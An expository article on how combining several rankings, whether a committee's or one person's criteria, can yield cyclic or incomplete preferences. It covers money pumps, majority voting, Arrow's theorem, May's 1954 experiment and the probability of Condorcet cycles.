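# Committee aggregation as a source of intransitive and incomplete preferences

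## Preferences, committees and two ways to lack a utility function

In the theory of choice, committee aggregation means combining several rankings of the same options into one set of preferences. The rankings can come from the members of an actual committee or from a single person who judges the options by several criteria, such as someone who ranks flats by rent, daylight and the journey to work. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, describes this kind of aggregation as one of two procedures that lead people into systematically inconsistent comparisons. Even when each ranking is orderly, the combined preferences may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, or may leave some pairs of options unranked, depending on how the rankings are combined. Either defect rules out the standard economic description of a rational chooser as someone who maximises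 a utility function.

### Preference relations and utility functions

A preference relation records which option a chooser prefers in each pair. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, picture it as the answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the chooser ticks one of three boxes: she prefers x, she prefers y, or she is indifferent, meaning she finds them equally desirable. There is no box for strength of feeling, so a weak preference and a strong one produce the same answer.

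In symbols, x ≽ y means that the chooser finds x at least as good as y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, is x ≽ y without y ≽ x. Indifference, x ~ y, is both at once. Economists usually impose two conditions:

- The record is complete if, for every pair, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).
- It is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. The same then holds for strict preference: a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z.

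Osborne and Rubinstein use the term "preference relation" only for records that are both complete and transitive. A looser sense that requires neither condition is more useful for committees, whose records often fail one of them.

A utility function u gives each option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. On a finite set of options, a record has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive, a theorem that Dean (2015) takes as his starting point in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. Any record that comes from comparing numbers has both properties, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the converse by building the function. They give utility 1 to the bottom options, those that the chooser finds no better than any other in the set. Completeness and transitivity guarantee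 that a finite set has at least one such option. They then set these options aside, give utility 2 to the bottom options among those that remain, and continue until every option has a number. For a chooser with a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d, this construction assigns 3 to a, 2 to b and c, and 1 to d. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 5, −1, −1 and −17 for a, b, c and d would do just as well.

No utility function can represent preferences that contain a cycle. If the chooser prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, then u(x) would have to be larger than u(y), u(y) larger than u(z), and u(z) larger than u(x), which is impossible. A utility function also can't represent a gap, meaning a pair of options where the chooser neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Whatever numbers x and y receive, the function attributes either a ranking or a tie to her. Preferences with gaps are called incomplete. If they contain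 no cycles, a weaker kind of function is still available. It gives x the larger number whenever the chooser prefers x to y, but it may also do so when she doesn't. As Dean points out, this means nobody can recover the preferences from the numbers.

Transitivity can also fail when preferences are acyclic (free of cycles). Rubinstein describes a chooser who likes larger numbers but cannot tell two of them apart unless they differ by at least 1. He is indifferent between 1.5 and 0.8, and between 0.8 and 0.3, but prefers 1.5 to 0.3. No utility function fits these preferences, because the two ties would force all three numbers to have equal utility. His strict preferences cannot form a cycle, because he only ever prefers a larger number to a smaller one.

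### Telling a gap from indifference

Someone who shrugs when offered an apple or an orange may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and the shrug looks the same either way. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, observes that the distinction would have no practical content unless the two also differed in some other behaviour. Relabelling every indifference in an orderly record of choices as a gap does not make the chooser any easier to exploit.

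The sweetening test distinguishes indifference from a gap. Suppose x is improved slightly to x+, so that the chooser prefers x+ to x. If she was indifferent between x and y, transitivity commits her to preferring x+ to y, but if she had a gap, she may still have no preference between x+ and y. Hare (2010) calls this kind of lack of preference "insensitive to mild sweetening".

The usual illustration is Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. A slightly improved legal career beats the original legal career but does not seem to beat the clarinet, so the two original careers cannot have been exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the corresponding argument about preferences to R. Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited it to Howard Raiffa, and to a hint in Leonard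 Savage's work of 1954.

Raz drew a conclusion about the value of the careers, and philosophers have disputed it. Some reply that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that the person doesn't know which. Others hold that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so that one of the ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which. On either view, a person who has no preference now still has a gap in their preferences, though the replies bear on whether the gap would last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that more reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that could not close at all.

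The sweetening test can wrongly indicate a gap in preferences when the chooser cannot detect small differences. Rubinstein's chooser, for example, is indifferent between 0 and 0.9. If the 0 is sweetened to 1, he prefers 1 to 0, because they differ by a full unit, but he still cannot tell 1 from 0.9. He behaves just as a chooser with a gap would, although he ticked "indifferent" both times. Inferring a gap from a lack of preference after sweetening assumes that indifference is transitive, so an experimenter who uses the test has to make sure that the subject can discriminate finely enough.

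### The money pump

The usual argument against having cyclic preferences is a story that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) tell in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. A Mr. S. can have any of three university posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

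The head of department knows Mr. S.'s preferences and charges him $25 for each change of post. Mr. S. starts as an assistant professor, pays $25 to become an associate professor, and pays another $25 to become a full professor. The head then offers him the assistant post for another $25. If Mr. S. accepts, he is back in his original post and $75 poorer, and his preferences give him the same reasons to repeat the trades. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the chooser, that together are certain to leave him worse off.

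Davidson and colleagues also used the case to make a simpler point. They held that a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers no other option to the one chosen, and in a cycle the chooser always prefers some other option. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the story as proof of exploitation, though later writers have mostly used it that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, which illustrates the money pump with a stamp collector who pays 10 cents a trade, lists two assumptions that the pump requires. The first is that the options can be combined with money. The second is that at every step, however much the chooser has already paid, some non-zero sum is worth paying for the swap. A collector who became unwilling to pay after the second round would lose only 60 cents.

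A more serious objection is that Mr. S. considers only one trade at a time. Suppose a chooser has the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x and holds x. A trader will offer her z for x, then y for z, and finally x for y at a small fee. Write x− for "x, less the fee", and suppose the fee is small enough that she prefers x− to y. If she knows the whole schedule, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave her with x−, and she prefers z to x−. She therefore accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and keeps z without paying anything.

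Gustafsson concedes this and rearranges the offers. In the "upfront" version of the pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the chooser again holds x, and accepting any offer ends the dealing:

1. The trader first offers x−, which amounts to charging her a fee to keep what she has.
2. If she refuses, he offers y.
3. If she refuses again, he offers z, and a third refusal leaves her with x, free of charge.

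At the third offer she would take z over x. The second offer is therefore a choice between y and z, and she would take y. That makes the first offer a choice between x− and y, and she takes x−. She has paid because she looked ahead, although refusing all three offers would have let her keep x for free. She could still adopt a plan at the start and stick to it against her later preferences, but Gustafsson rejects this defence too. The case against cycles therefore survives the objection from foresight, though it still assumes that the chooser decides at each point by her preferences among the options left. Whether a trader can do anything comparable to a chooser with incomplete preferences is still disputed.

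### Three criteria and three rules

An inner voter is anything inside the chooser that has its own ranking of the options. It may be a criterion, an attribute of the options or a subagent. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the inner voters' rankings or scores into the whole chooser's preferences. The table below shows the scores of three options on three criteria, where higher is better.

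| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings follow the same pattern as those in Rubinstein's example, with scores added. Each criterion's ranking is complete and transitive, and its scores are a utility function for it. Yet majority rule produces the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x. The unanimity rule, which prefers one option to another only if no inner voter objects and at least one is in favour, leaves every pair unranked. Adding up the scores produces indifference among all three options. The sweetening test distinguishes this indifference from the unanimity rule's lack of a ranking. If x's first score rises from 3 to 3.1, the sum puts x on top, while unanimity still ranks nothing.

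The rules also require different information. Majority and unanimity need only the order within each column. A sum needs scores on a common scale, so that a point of daylight is worth a point of rent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that people are often uncertain or disagree about how to convert between criteria. Majority rule avoids the conversion but gives every criterion equal weight. Equal weight is easier to defend for citizens than for a building's cost and beauty. Another common approach treats every conflict between criteria as a tie. It gives the same answer as the sum on this table, but elsewhere a trivial drawback on one criterion can cancel a large advantage on another.

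No rule that uses only rankings avoids all such costs. The same entry reports a theorem by Steedman and Krause (1986) that no rule for deriving overall preferences from several partial rankings satisfies four plausible conditions and also yields a complete and transitive result. Summing escapes the theorem only because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

### What a committee model of one person claims

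Economists use utility functions to describe people's choices, without supposing that people carry these functions in their heads. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* interprets preference relations in the same way, with a person choosing "as if" she were trying to pick the best available option. Under a committee model, the person likewise chooses as if some aggregation rule were at work on a set of inner rankings, and the model is right or wrong according to how well it fits her choices.

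Some writers do mean more than this. The essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* treats the mind as a set of subagents with different goals and no clear hierarchy, and asks how they could behave coherently together. The comparison between a divided mind and a divided state goes back to Plato. But a committee model can fit a person's choices even if the person's mind is not made up of subagents.

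Committee aggregation can also be the wrong explanation of intransitive choices that seem to fit it. Osborne and Rubinstein invite readers to compare nine holiday packages, two at a time, each described by its city, hotel, food and price. Of about 1,300 people who had answered by April 2018, only 15 per cent gave fully transitive answers, and the median respondent violated transitivity in 6 of the 84 possible triples. Conflict among the four attributes can't explain all of these violations. A quarter of the respondents violated transitivity in a triple where two of the three options were the same weekend in Paris, with its features listed in a different order. No fixed rule for combining the attributes can produce that result, since the attributes were identical, so the order of the words must have caused it. A change of mind between questions can also look like a cycle, which is one reason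 why Davidson and colleagues prefer to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with single choices as evidence for them.

Gaps raise the same difficulty. Any transitive record with gaps over a finite set of options fits some committee that decides by unanimity (the smallest number of rankings needed is called the record's order dimension). But a person may leave a pair unranked because she knows too little about the options or has not had time to think. The committee would still describe her choices correctly, but it would be a mistake to expect her to behave in other ways like a real committee, whose members can bargain and trade votes.

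## How majority voting among criteria produces cycles

In the table of three options and three criteria, majority rule ranks each pair by counting the criteria that favour each option. Option x scores higher than y on criteria 1 and 3, y scores higher than z on criteria 1 and 2, and z scores higher than x on criteria 2 and 3. The first option in each pair wins by two votes to one, so the chooser prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Each entry below is the first option's score minus the second's.

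| Comparison | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Votes | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | +1 | −2 | +1 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| y against z | +1 | +1 | −2 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| z against x | −2 | +1 | +1 | 2 to 1 | 0 |

The cycle is possible because a different pair of criteria forms the majority in each vote. Criterion 1 is in the majority for x over y and for y over z. Its own ranking is transitive, so it also ranks x above z, but the other two criteria both rank z above x and outvote it.

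### Why a sum of scores cannot cycle

Suppose x's first score rises from 3 to 5. No vote changes, because x was already ahead of y and z on criterion 1 and a vote records only which option is ahead. Option z still beats x by majority vote, although it now trails by 4 points on criterion 1 and leads by only 1 on each of the others. But x now has 8 points in total, while y and z have 6 each, so a chooser who adds up the scores ranks x first.

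Adding up scores can never produce a cycle, because the differences cancel around the loop. On criterion 1, x leads y by 1, y leads z by 1, and z trails x by 2, so the differences add up to zero. This holds for every criterion and any scores, since (x − y) + (y − z) + (z − x) = 0. The three sums in the last column therefore also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, as a cycle would require. Majority rule replaces each difference with +1 or −1 before adding. Criterion 1 then contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 around the loop, because the difference of 2 now counts the same as a difference of 1. The other two criteria also contribute 1 each, and the total of 3 is enough for a one-vote margin in every comparison.

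Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), classify majority rule as an additive difference rule. A chooser using such a rule takes the difference between two options on each criterion, applies a function f to each difference, and adds up the results. If f(a + b) always equals f(a) + f(b), the rule amounts to comparing the options' totals, and the preferences are transitive. Majority rule fails this condition because f(1) and f(2) are both 1, so f(1 + 1) does not equal f(1) + f(1).

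Transitivity also fails for many rules that take some account of the size of differences. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, imagines scientists who judge three theories, D, E and F, by explanatory power and simplicity. D explains much more than E and is a little more complicated, and E compares with F in the same way. A little extra complication hardly matters, so D beats E and E beats F. But F is so much simpler than D that this outweighs D's explanatory lead, and F beats D. For example, suppose a one-step advantage in explanatory power is worth 2 points and a two-step advantage 4, while a one-step advantage in simplicity is worth 0 and a two-step advantage 5. Then D beats E by 2 to 0, E beats F by 2 to 0, and F beats D by 5 to 4.

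Baumann rejects the obvious remedy of computing each theory's overall goodness separately, because it assumes that only one criterion matters in the end. This objection seems too strong. Scientists who judge that F's simplicity outweighs D's explanatory power are already trading one criterion against the other, and doing so at a constant rate would not commit them to a further quality called goodness.

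### From elections to a single chooser

The idea began with elections. In the thirteenth century the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed that voters compare candidates two at a time, and in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that the resulting majorities can form a cycle. Few people call an electorate irrational for this. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite Peter Fishburn, who argued in 1970 that it is unreasonable to demand transitivity of social choice because majority rule violates it.

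Kenneth May, an American mathematician, applied the voting paradox to a single person. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, recounts that May became interested in majority decisions in the late 1940s and presented his argument to the Econometric Society in Chicago in December 1952. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that a person who judges options by several conflicting criteria is like an electorate, that cycles should therefore be expected, and that utility theory fails wherever they occur. May thought this happened in many economic situations. In consumer theory, for example, buyers choose between bundles of different goods, which they may well rank by conflicting criteria.

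Later writers have used the same table with other options. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi credits May with the point and illustrates it with someone who ranks three universities by research, teaching and outside impact.

A majority model is easy to fit, however, if the modeller may choose the criteria freely. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that simple majority voting can produce any pattern of preferences. A given pattern can be built by adding two voters for every pair in which it places a above b. One voter ranks a first, b second and the remaining options after them. The other ranks the remaining options in the reverse order, followed by a and then b. The two voters cancel out on every pair except a and b, where both favour a, so all the voters together produce the whole pattern,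 including any cycles. Choices are therefore evidence of majority voting only if there is independent reason to think that the chooser uses those criteria.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that other rules based on rankings have defects too. Applied to criteria, it concerns rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

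- If every criterion places x above y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how the criteria rank x and y.
- No single criterion settles every pair regardless of the others.

Majority rule meets all three conditions, but its results are not always transitive. A chooser could instead give each option 3 points for first place on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third, and add up the points. That always yields a transitive ranking, but it breaks the second condition. In the table, x and y tie at 6 points. If z becomes unavailable, first place is worth 2 points and second place 1, so x beats y by 5 to 4, although nothing about x or y has changed. Adding up real measurements avoids this problem, because a flat's rent does not depend on which other flats are on the market.

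Arrow's theorem is less troubling for one person than for a society, partly because a single criterion can settle all of someone's choices without injustice to anyone, while a citizen who settles every public question alone is a dictator. The theorem also allows only rankings as inputs, and economists have long doubted that anyone can compare the strength of one citizen's preferences with another's. A single person can at least try to say how much extra rent a brighter flat is worth. If she succeeds, she can add up scores instead of relying on rankings alone, so Steedman and Krause's theorem does not apply to her either.

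Some choosers have only rankings to work with. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice who wants to buy a computer and knows nothing about the market except how several consumer magazines rank the models. Preferring whichever model most magazines rank higher is sensible, but it can produce a cycle. Since Arrow's theorem shows that other ways of combining rankings also have faults, Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that a cycle may sometimes be the lesser problem.

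### May's experiment with marriage partners

May tested his idea on 62 college students, who chose between three hypothetical marriage partners.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The rankings match those in the earlier table, so majority voting predicts a preference for x over y, y over z, and z over x. According to Moscati, May showed the students one pair at a time, on different occasions, and did not let them report indifference.

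Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 per cent, chose in a cycle, all in the predicted direction. May took this as a sign that they were picking whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. The other 45 students gave transitive answers, and 21 of those ranked the partners from most to least intelligent. These 21 and the 17 who cycled disagreed only about x and z, so at least 38 students chose x over y, and at least 38 chose y over z.

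The most impressive part of the result is that all 17 cycles ran in the predicted direction. If cycles came from careless answers and were equally likely to run either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 131,072. But careless answers could favor one direction. A student who really ranks the partners by intelligence would produce the predicted cycle with one slip, on x and z, but would need two slips to produce the opposite cycle. Even so, slips are an unlikely explanation. If all 38 students had held that order, 17 of them would have slipped on x and z, which should be the easiest pair to judge because they are the furthest apart in the order.

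Changing preferences are a more serious rival explanation. A student might consult just one criterion, picked at random, each time she chooses. Two of the three criteria favour x over y, two favour y over z, and two favour z over x, so she makes each of these choices with probability 2/3 and completes the predicted cycle with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30 per cent. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) uses the same three rankings as its extreme case of preferences that are always transitive but vary from one choice to the next. A class of such students would produce about as many predicted cycles as May found, without anyone counting criteria. It would fit the rest of his data less well, since only about 9 of the 62 students would give the order x, y, z, compared with 21 in May's class. A mixed class, in which some students always went by intelligence,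 would fit better.

May could have separated these explanations by asking each student again. Someone who counts criteria would repeat the cycle, while someone who picks a criterion at random would repeat it less than a third of the time. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) note that people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. They therefore define a person as preferring a to b if her probability of choosing a is more than half, which nobody can estimate from one choice per pair. They also mention reading a cycle as indifference among all three options, but they expect that this would make indifference turn up everywhere. Some later critics similarly attributed May's cycles to indifference, which he did not let students report.

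Moscati describes another experiment from the 1950s, in which the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every possible pair from a list of 13, and asked them again two months later. He counted 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 per cent of the first set did not recur. Rose blamed carelessness and forced choices between crimes that the students thought about equally serious. May's cycles might have been just as short-lived. But Rose had not chosen his crimes to set criteria against one another, so there was no reason for his cycles to run in any particular direction.

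At the session where May spoke, Andreas Papandreou reported no evidence against transitivity. His 18 students chose between bundles of four tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert, two of each, or one game and three concerts. At least 704 of his 810 results were compatible with a probabilistic version of transitivity. This is consistent with May's account if the criteria are the number of games and the number of concerts. Those criteria rank the bundles in opposite orders, so every vote is a tie and majority voting predicts no cycle.

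In May's experiment, a sizeable minority of students chose as majority voting predicts, on options designed to produce cycles. They answered only once, so the experiment cannot show that any of them had stable cyclic preferences. Newer evidence against such preferences comes from *Transitive Mate Preferences*, where people chose repeatedly between potential partners and transitive models fitted their choices better than intransitive ones.

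### Gambles with outcomes as voters

States of the world can also take the place of voters. Suppose the three columns of the original table are equally likely states, and the scores are payoffs. Option x then pays more than y in two of the three states, y pays more than z in two, and z pays more than x in two. Someone who follows the most probable winner rule, which always selects the gamble more likely to pay the higher amount, therefore has the same cycle of preferences as before.

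In this case a single state fixes the payoffs of all three gambles. In 1959 the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula showed that the cycle can also arise when the gambles are independent of one another. Butler and Pogrebna illustrate the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox with three investment portfolios:

- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million with probability 1/3.
- B pays $3 million for certain.
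- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million with probability 2/3.

A beats B whenever A pays $4 million, which has probability 2/3. B beats C whenever C pays $2 million, which also has probability 2/3. To compare C with A, treat each as having three equally likely payoffs: 5, 2 and 2 for C, and 4, 4 and 1 for A. This gives nine equally likely combinations, which act as nine voters. C wins the three in which it pays 5 and the two in which it pays 2 and A pays 1. C therefore beats A with probability 5/9, which completes the cycle.

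A usually beats B by $1 million but loses by $2 million the rest of the time. The rule still favours A because it depends only on how often each portfolio wins, not by how much, which is the same flaw as in majority voting among criteria. All three portfolios have an expected payoff of $3 million, so a chooser who ranks them by expected payoff is indifferent among them. Steinhaus and Trybula proved that when three independent gambles form such a cycle, the smallest of the three winning probabilities cannot exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8 per cent. They applied the result to the strength of steel bars, where type A may usually be stronger than type B, B than C, and C than A.

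### Are some cycles reasonable?

Sometimes a person should choose the most probable winner even if the resulting choices form a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit borrow an example from Colin Blyth about three runners. A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Someone betting on two-runner races for a fixed prize should back A against B, B against C, and C against A. These bets form a cycle because the runners' odds do, and any other pattern would be a mistake because it would back the less likely winner in at least one race.

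No one can use the bettor as a money pump either. If he has backed A against B, he won't pay to switch his bet to C, who isn't in the race. He might pay to have C replace B and to switch his bet to C. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.65. The change would then raise his chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65. He wouldn't pay for any further change, because no other race offers him a better chance.

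The bettor is right, but he is a weak counterexample to transitivity. A bet on A against B and a bet on A against C are different options, and once each description includes the opponent, his preferences follow the probability of winning and contain no cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit largely accept this. They call his preferences well ordered and suggest that perhaps only choices, not preferences, are ever intransitive.

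Blyth extended the argument to someone choosing between three pies, where apple is more likely than not to taste better than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. The statistician John Pratt replied that a criterion that leads to cycles is a bad criterion and gives no reason to abandon transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth that people may maximise whatever they like, but they doubt that many diners want to maximise their chance of getting the best pie available. Most would prefer a delicious pie that is second best in its selection to a horrible one that is the best in another.

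Someone who weighs criteria is usually more like the diner than the bettor, since the flat she turns down doesn't make the one she chooses darker or more expensive. For such cases, Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend majority voting as convenient. Counting criteria is easier than working out how much of one is worth how much of another, and it gives the chooser a reason to pick something when the options are otherwise equal. But even a rule that requires an option to win on eleven of twelve equally important criteria can produce a cycle once there are twelve options, although a chooser who has only rankings would be tempted to conclude that an option with such a large majority is better.

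They also observe that majority rule is more attractive the more a choice resembles a public one. A benevolent dictator who wants to give his subjects what they would have chosen has reason to imitate their vote. A panel of doctors treating one patient has less reason to decide by majority vote, because only one person's welfare is at stake. A person weighing criteria for her own benefit is more like the doctors than the dictator.

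The money pump threatens this chooser, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit claim immunity from it only where the comparison is part of what the chooser cares about. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can also manipulate her. If she discards an option as soon as it loses, someone who wants her to end up with y need only offer her x and z first. She discards x, and y then beats z.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit reply that avoiding cycles has drawbacks too, and they compare simple rules of choice with rounding in arithmetic. That is a fair defence for someone who chooses once among options of similar merit and has no trader to deal with. They add that an intransitive rule may only reverse the order of nearly equivalent options. This is true of a rule that ignores only small differences, but majority voting also ignores large ones. When x's first score was 5, majority rule ranked z above x even though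 x had two more points in total, and it would still do so if that score were 500.

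## How likely majority cycles are when criteria agree or conflict

The majority cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x requires at least one voter with each of three rankings. Any two majorities of the same voters have at least one voter in common. So if one majority prefers x to y and another prefers y to z, at least one voter has both preferences and ranks the options x, y, z. By the same reasoning, the other majorities in the cycle require a voter with the ranking y, z, x and a voter with the ranking z, x, y. These rankings are rotations of one another, since moving the first option to the end turns each into the next.

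With three voters, a majority cycle occurs only if each voter holds a different one of the three rotations. This can happen in six ways for each of the cycle's two directions, which makes 12 cyclic profiles (a profile lists one ranking for each voter). Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 profiles in total. If all are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6 per cent.

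Under the assumption that social choice theorists call the impartial culture, each voter draws a ranking independently of the others, and every ranking is equally likely. This describes both voters and criteria poorly, but it gives a benchmark for measuring the effects of agreement and conflict.

### More voters and more options

As the number of voters grows, the chance of a cycle among three options rises to 8.8 per cent. In *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, Mossel (2020) traces the calculation to Guilbaud in 1952.

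Each voter's ranking gives three votes, on x over y, y over z, and z over x, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Of the eight possible sign patterns, three pluses and three minuses are ruled out because either would be a cycle in the voter's own ranking. Any two of the votes agree in two of the remaining six patterns and disagree in four, so their product averages (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. This is also their correlation, since each vote has mean 0 and variance 1. Summing the votes over all voters gives three margins with the same pairwise correlation, and for a large electorate the central limit theorem makes the margins jointly normal.

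Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.3918 for ρ = −1/3. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign. Let P be the probability of this. In a cycle, all three pairs of margins match in sign, and otherwise exactly one pair does, so the expected number of matching pairs is 3P + (1 − P) = 1 + 2P. This must equal 3 × 0.3918 = 1.1754, so P = 0.088.

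If the three pairwise majority margins were independent and equally likely to go either way, two of the eight possible sign patterns would be cycles, so a cycle would occur 25 per cent of the time. The true figure is much lower because each voter's ranking is free of cycles, which makes the margins depend on one another in a way that favours a consistent majority ranking.

The probability of a cycle also depends on what "random" means. The impartial anonymous culture treats every possible tally of voters across the six rankings as equally likely, which allows for electorates that lean heavily one way. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a limit of 1/16, or 6.25 per cent, under that assumption.

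Cycles become more common as options are added. The table below shows the chance that there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects these figures for the impartial culture.

| Options | No Condorcet winner, 3 voters | No Condorcet winner, very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
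| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

These figures understate how often cycles occur, because a cycle can also arise among the options that a Condorcet winner beats. With very many voters, Harrison-Trainor puts the chance of a cycle somewhere in the preferences at 26 per cent for four options and 47 per cent for five. Someone who only wants to pick the best flat can ignore a cycle among flats she would reject anyway, but an experimenter who asks about every pair will find it.

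With enough options, a cycle is almost certain. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for three or more voters by dividing the options into separate small groups. Each group has a fixed, independent chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that no group contains one shrinks exponentially as the number of groups grows. With three voters, one triple in 18 is cyclic on average, so ten options, which contain 120 triples, should produce between six and seven cyclic triples.

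### Criteria that partly agree

Criteria are usually related. A well-built flat, for example, tends to be both quiet and warm. A simple model assigns each of three criteria a common ranking of the options with probability λ, and a random ranking otherwise.

The common ranking then has probability (1 + 5λ)/6 on each criterion, and each of the other five has probability (1 − λ)/6. A cycle still requires all three rotations, and the 12 cyclic profiles have a total probability of (1 − λ)²(1 + 2λ)/18. This is 5.6 per cent when λ is 0, 2.8 per cent when λ is 0.5 and 0.6 per cent when λ is 0.8. When λ is 0.5, two criteria agree about a given pair of options 62.5 per cent of the time, so even loose agreement halves the probability of a cycle.

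In a large electorate, even slight agreement of this kind makes a Condorcet winner almost certain. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, study the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more swaps of neighbouring options separate it from a reference ranking. Even if this effect is weak, the probability that the reference ranking's top option is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as voters are added. The same happens in the copying model for any λ above 0, because the common ranking has a small expected lead on every pair, and in a large electorate a small expected lead makes a majority nearly certain. A person's three criteria are too few for a small expected lead to do this.

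### Removing the options that nobody would choose

Agreement among criteria also makes it more likely that one option beats another on all of them. People rarely deliberate about a flat that is more expensive, darker and further from work than another on the list. They rule it out, or the landlord lowers the rent. Every comparison among the remaining options then involves some conflict between criteria.

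Of the 216 equally likely profiles, 102 have no option that another beats on every criterion. If the first criterion ranks the options x, y, z, then for each pair of options, at least one of the other two criteria must reverse that order, and 17 of their 36 combinations do so. Multiplying by the six possible rankings for the first criterion gives 102. All 12 cyclic profiles are among these 102, because every vote in a three-voter cycle is 2 to 1. The chance of a cycle among these profiles is therefore 12/102, or 11.8 per cent, about double the 5.6 per cent for all 216.

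The same filter can be applied to the copying model.

| λ | Cycles among all triples | Triples with no dominated option | Cycles among those triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 47% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 30% | 9.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 11% | 5.1% |

At λ = 0.8, cycles are rare mainly because the criteria usually leave nothing to deliberate about. In the one in nine triples where a real choice remains, agreement loses most of its protective effect, and majority voting cycles almost as often as it does among unrelated criteria with no filter.

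With three criteria, the filter requires every vote to be as close as possible. Large electorates show a similar effect. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, under the impartial culture, a paradox becomes more likely when every pairwise vote is almost tied. For three options, all eight patterns of majorities become equally likely, so the chance of a cycle is 25 per cent.

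Conflict between criteria doesn't always lead to cycles. If two of three criteria rank the options in opposite orders, they cancel out in every vote and the third criterion decides, so the result is transitive. For example, if price and size rank the options in opposite orders, a buyer whose only other criterion is daylight will follow daylight. Cycles require a three-way conflict in which each criterion's ranking is a rotation of the others.

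This is also why the impartial culture is not the worst case, though it is often thought to be. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, a paper in the reference list of *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022), has a title that can be true only if cultures with a built-in cycle are excluded. If each voter draws at random from just the three rotations x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, three voters produce a cycle with probability 6/27, or 22 per cent. A large electorate is almost certain to produce one, since about two thirds of the voters favour x over y, about two thirds favour y over z, and about two thirds favour z over x.

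### Conditions that rule cycles out

The best-known condition that prevents cycles is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, explains it with options arranged along a line, such as budgets of different sizes or sites along a road. A voter's ranking is single-peaked if she has a favourite point on the line and, on each side of it, prefers closer options to more distant ones. All the voters must share one line, but their favourites can differ.

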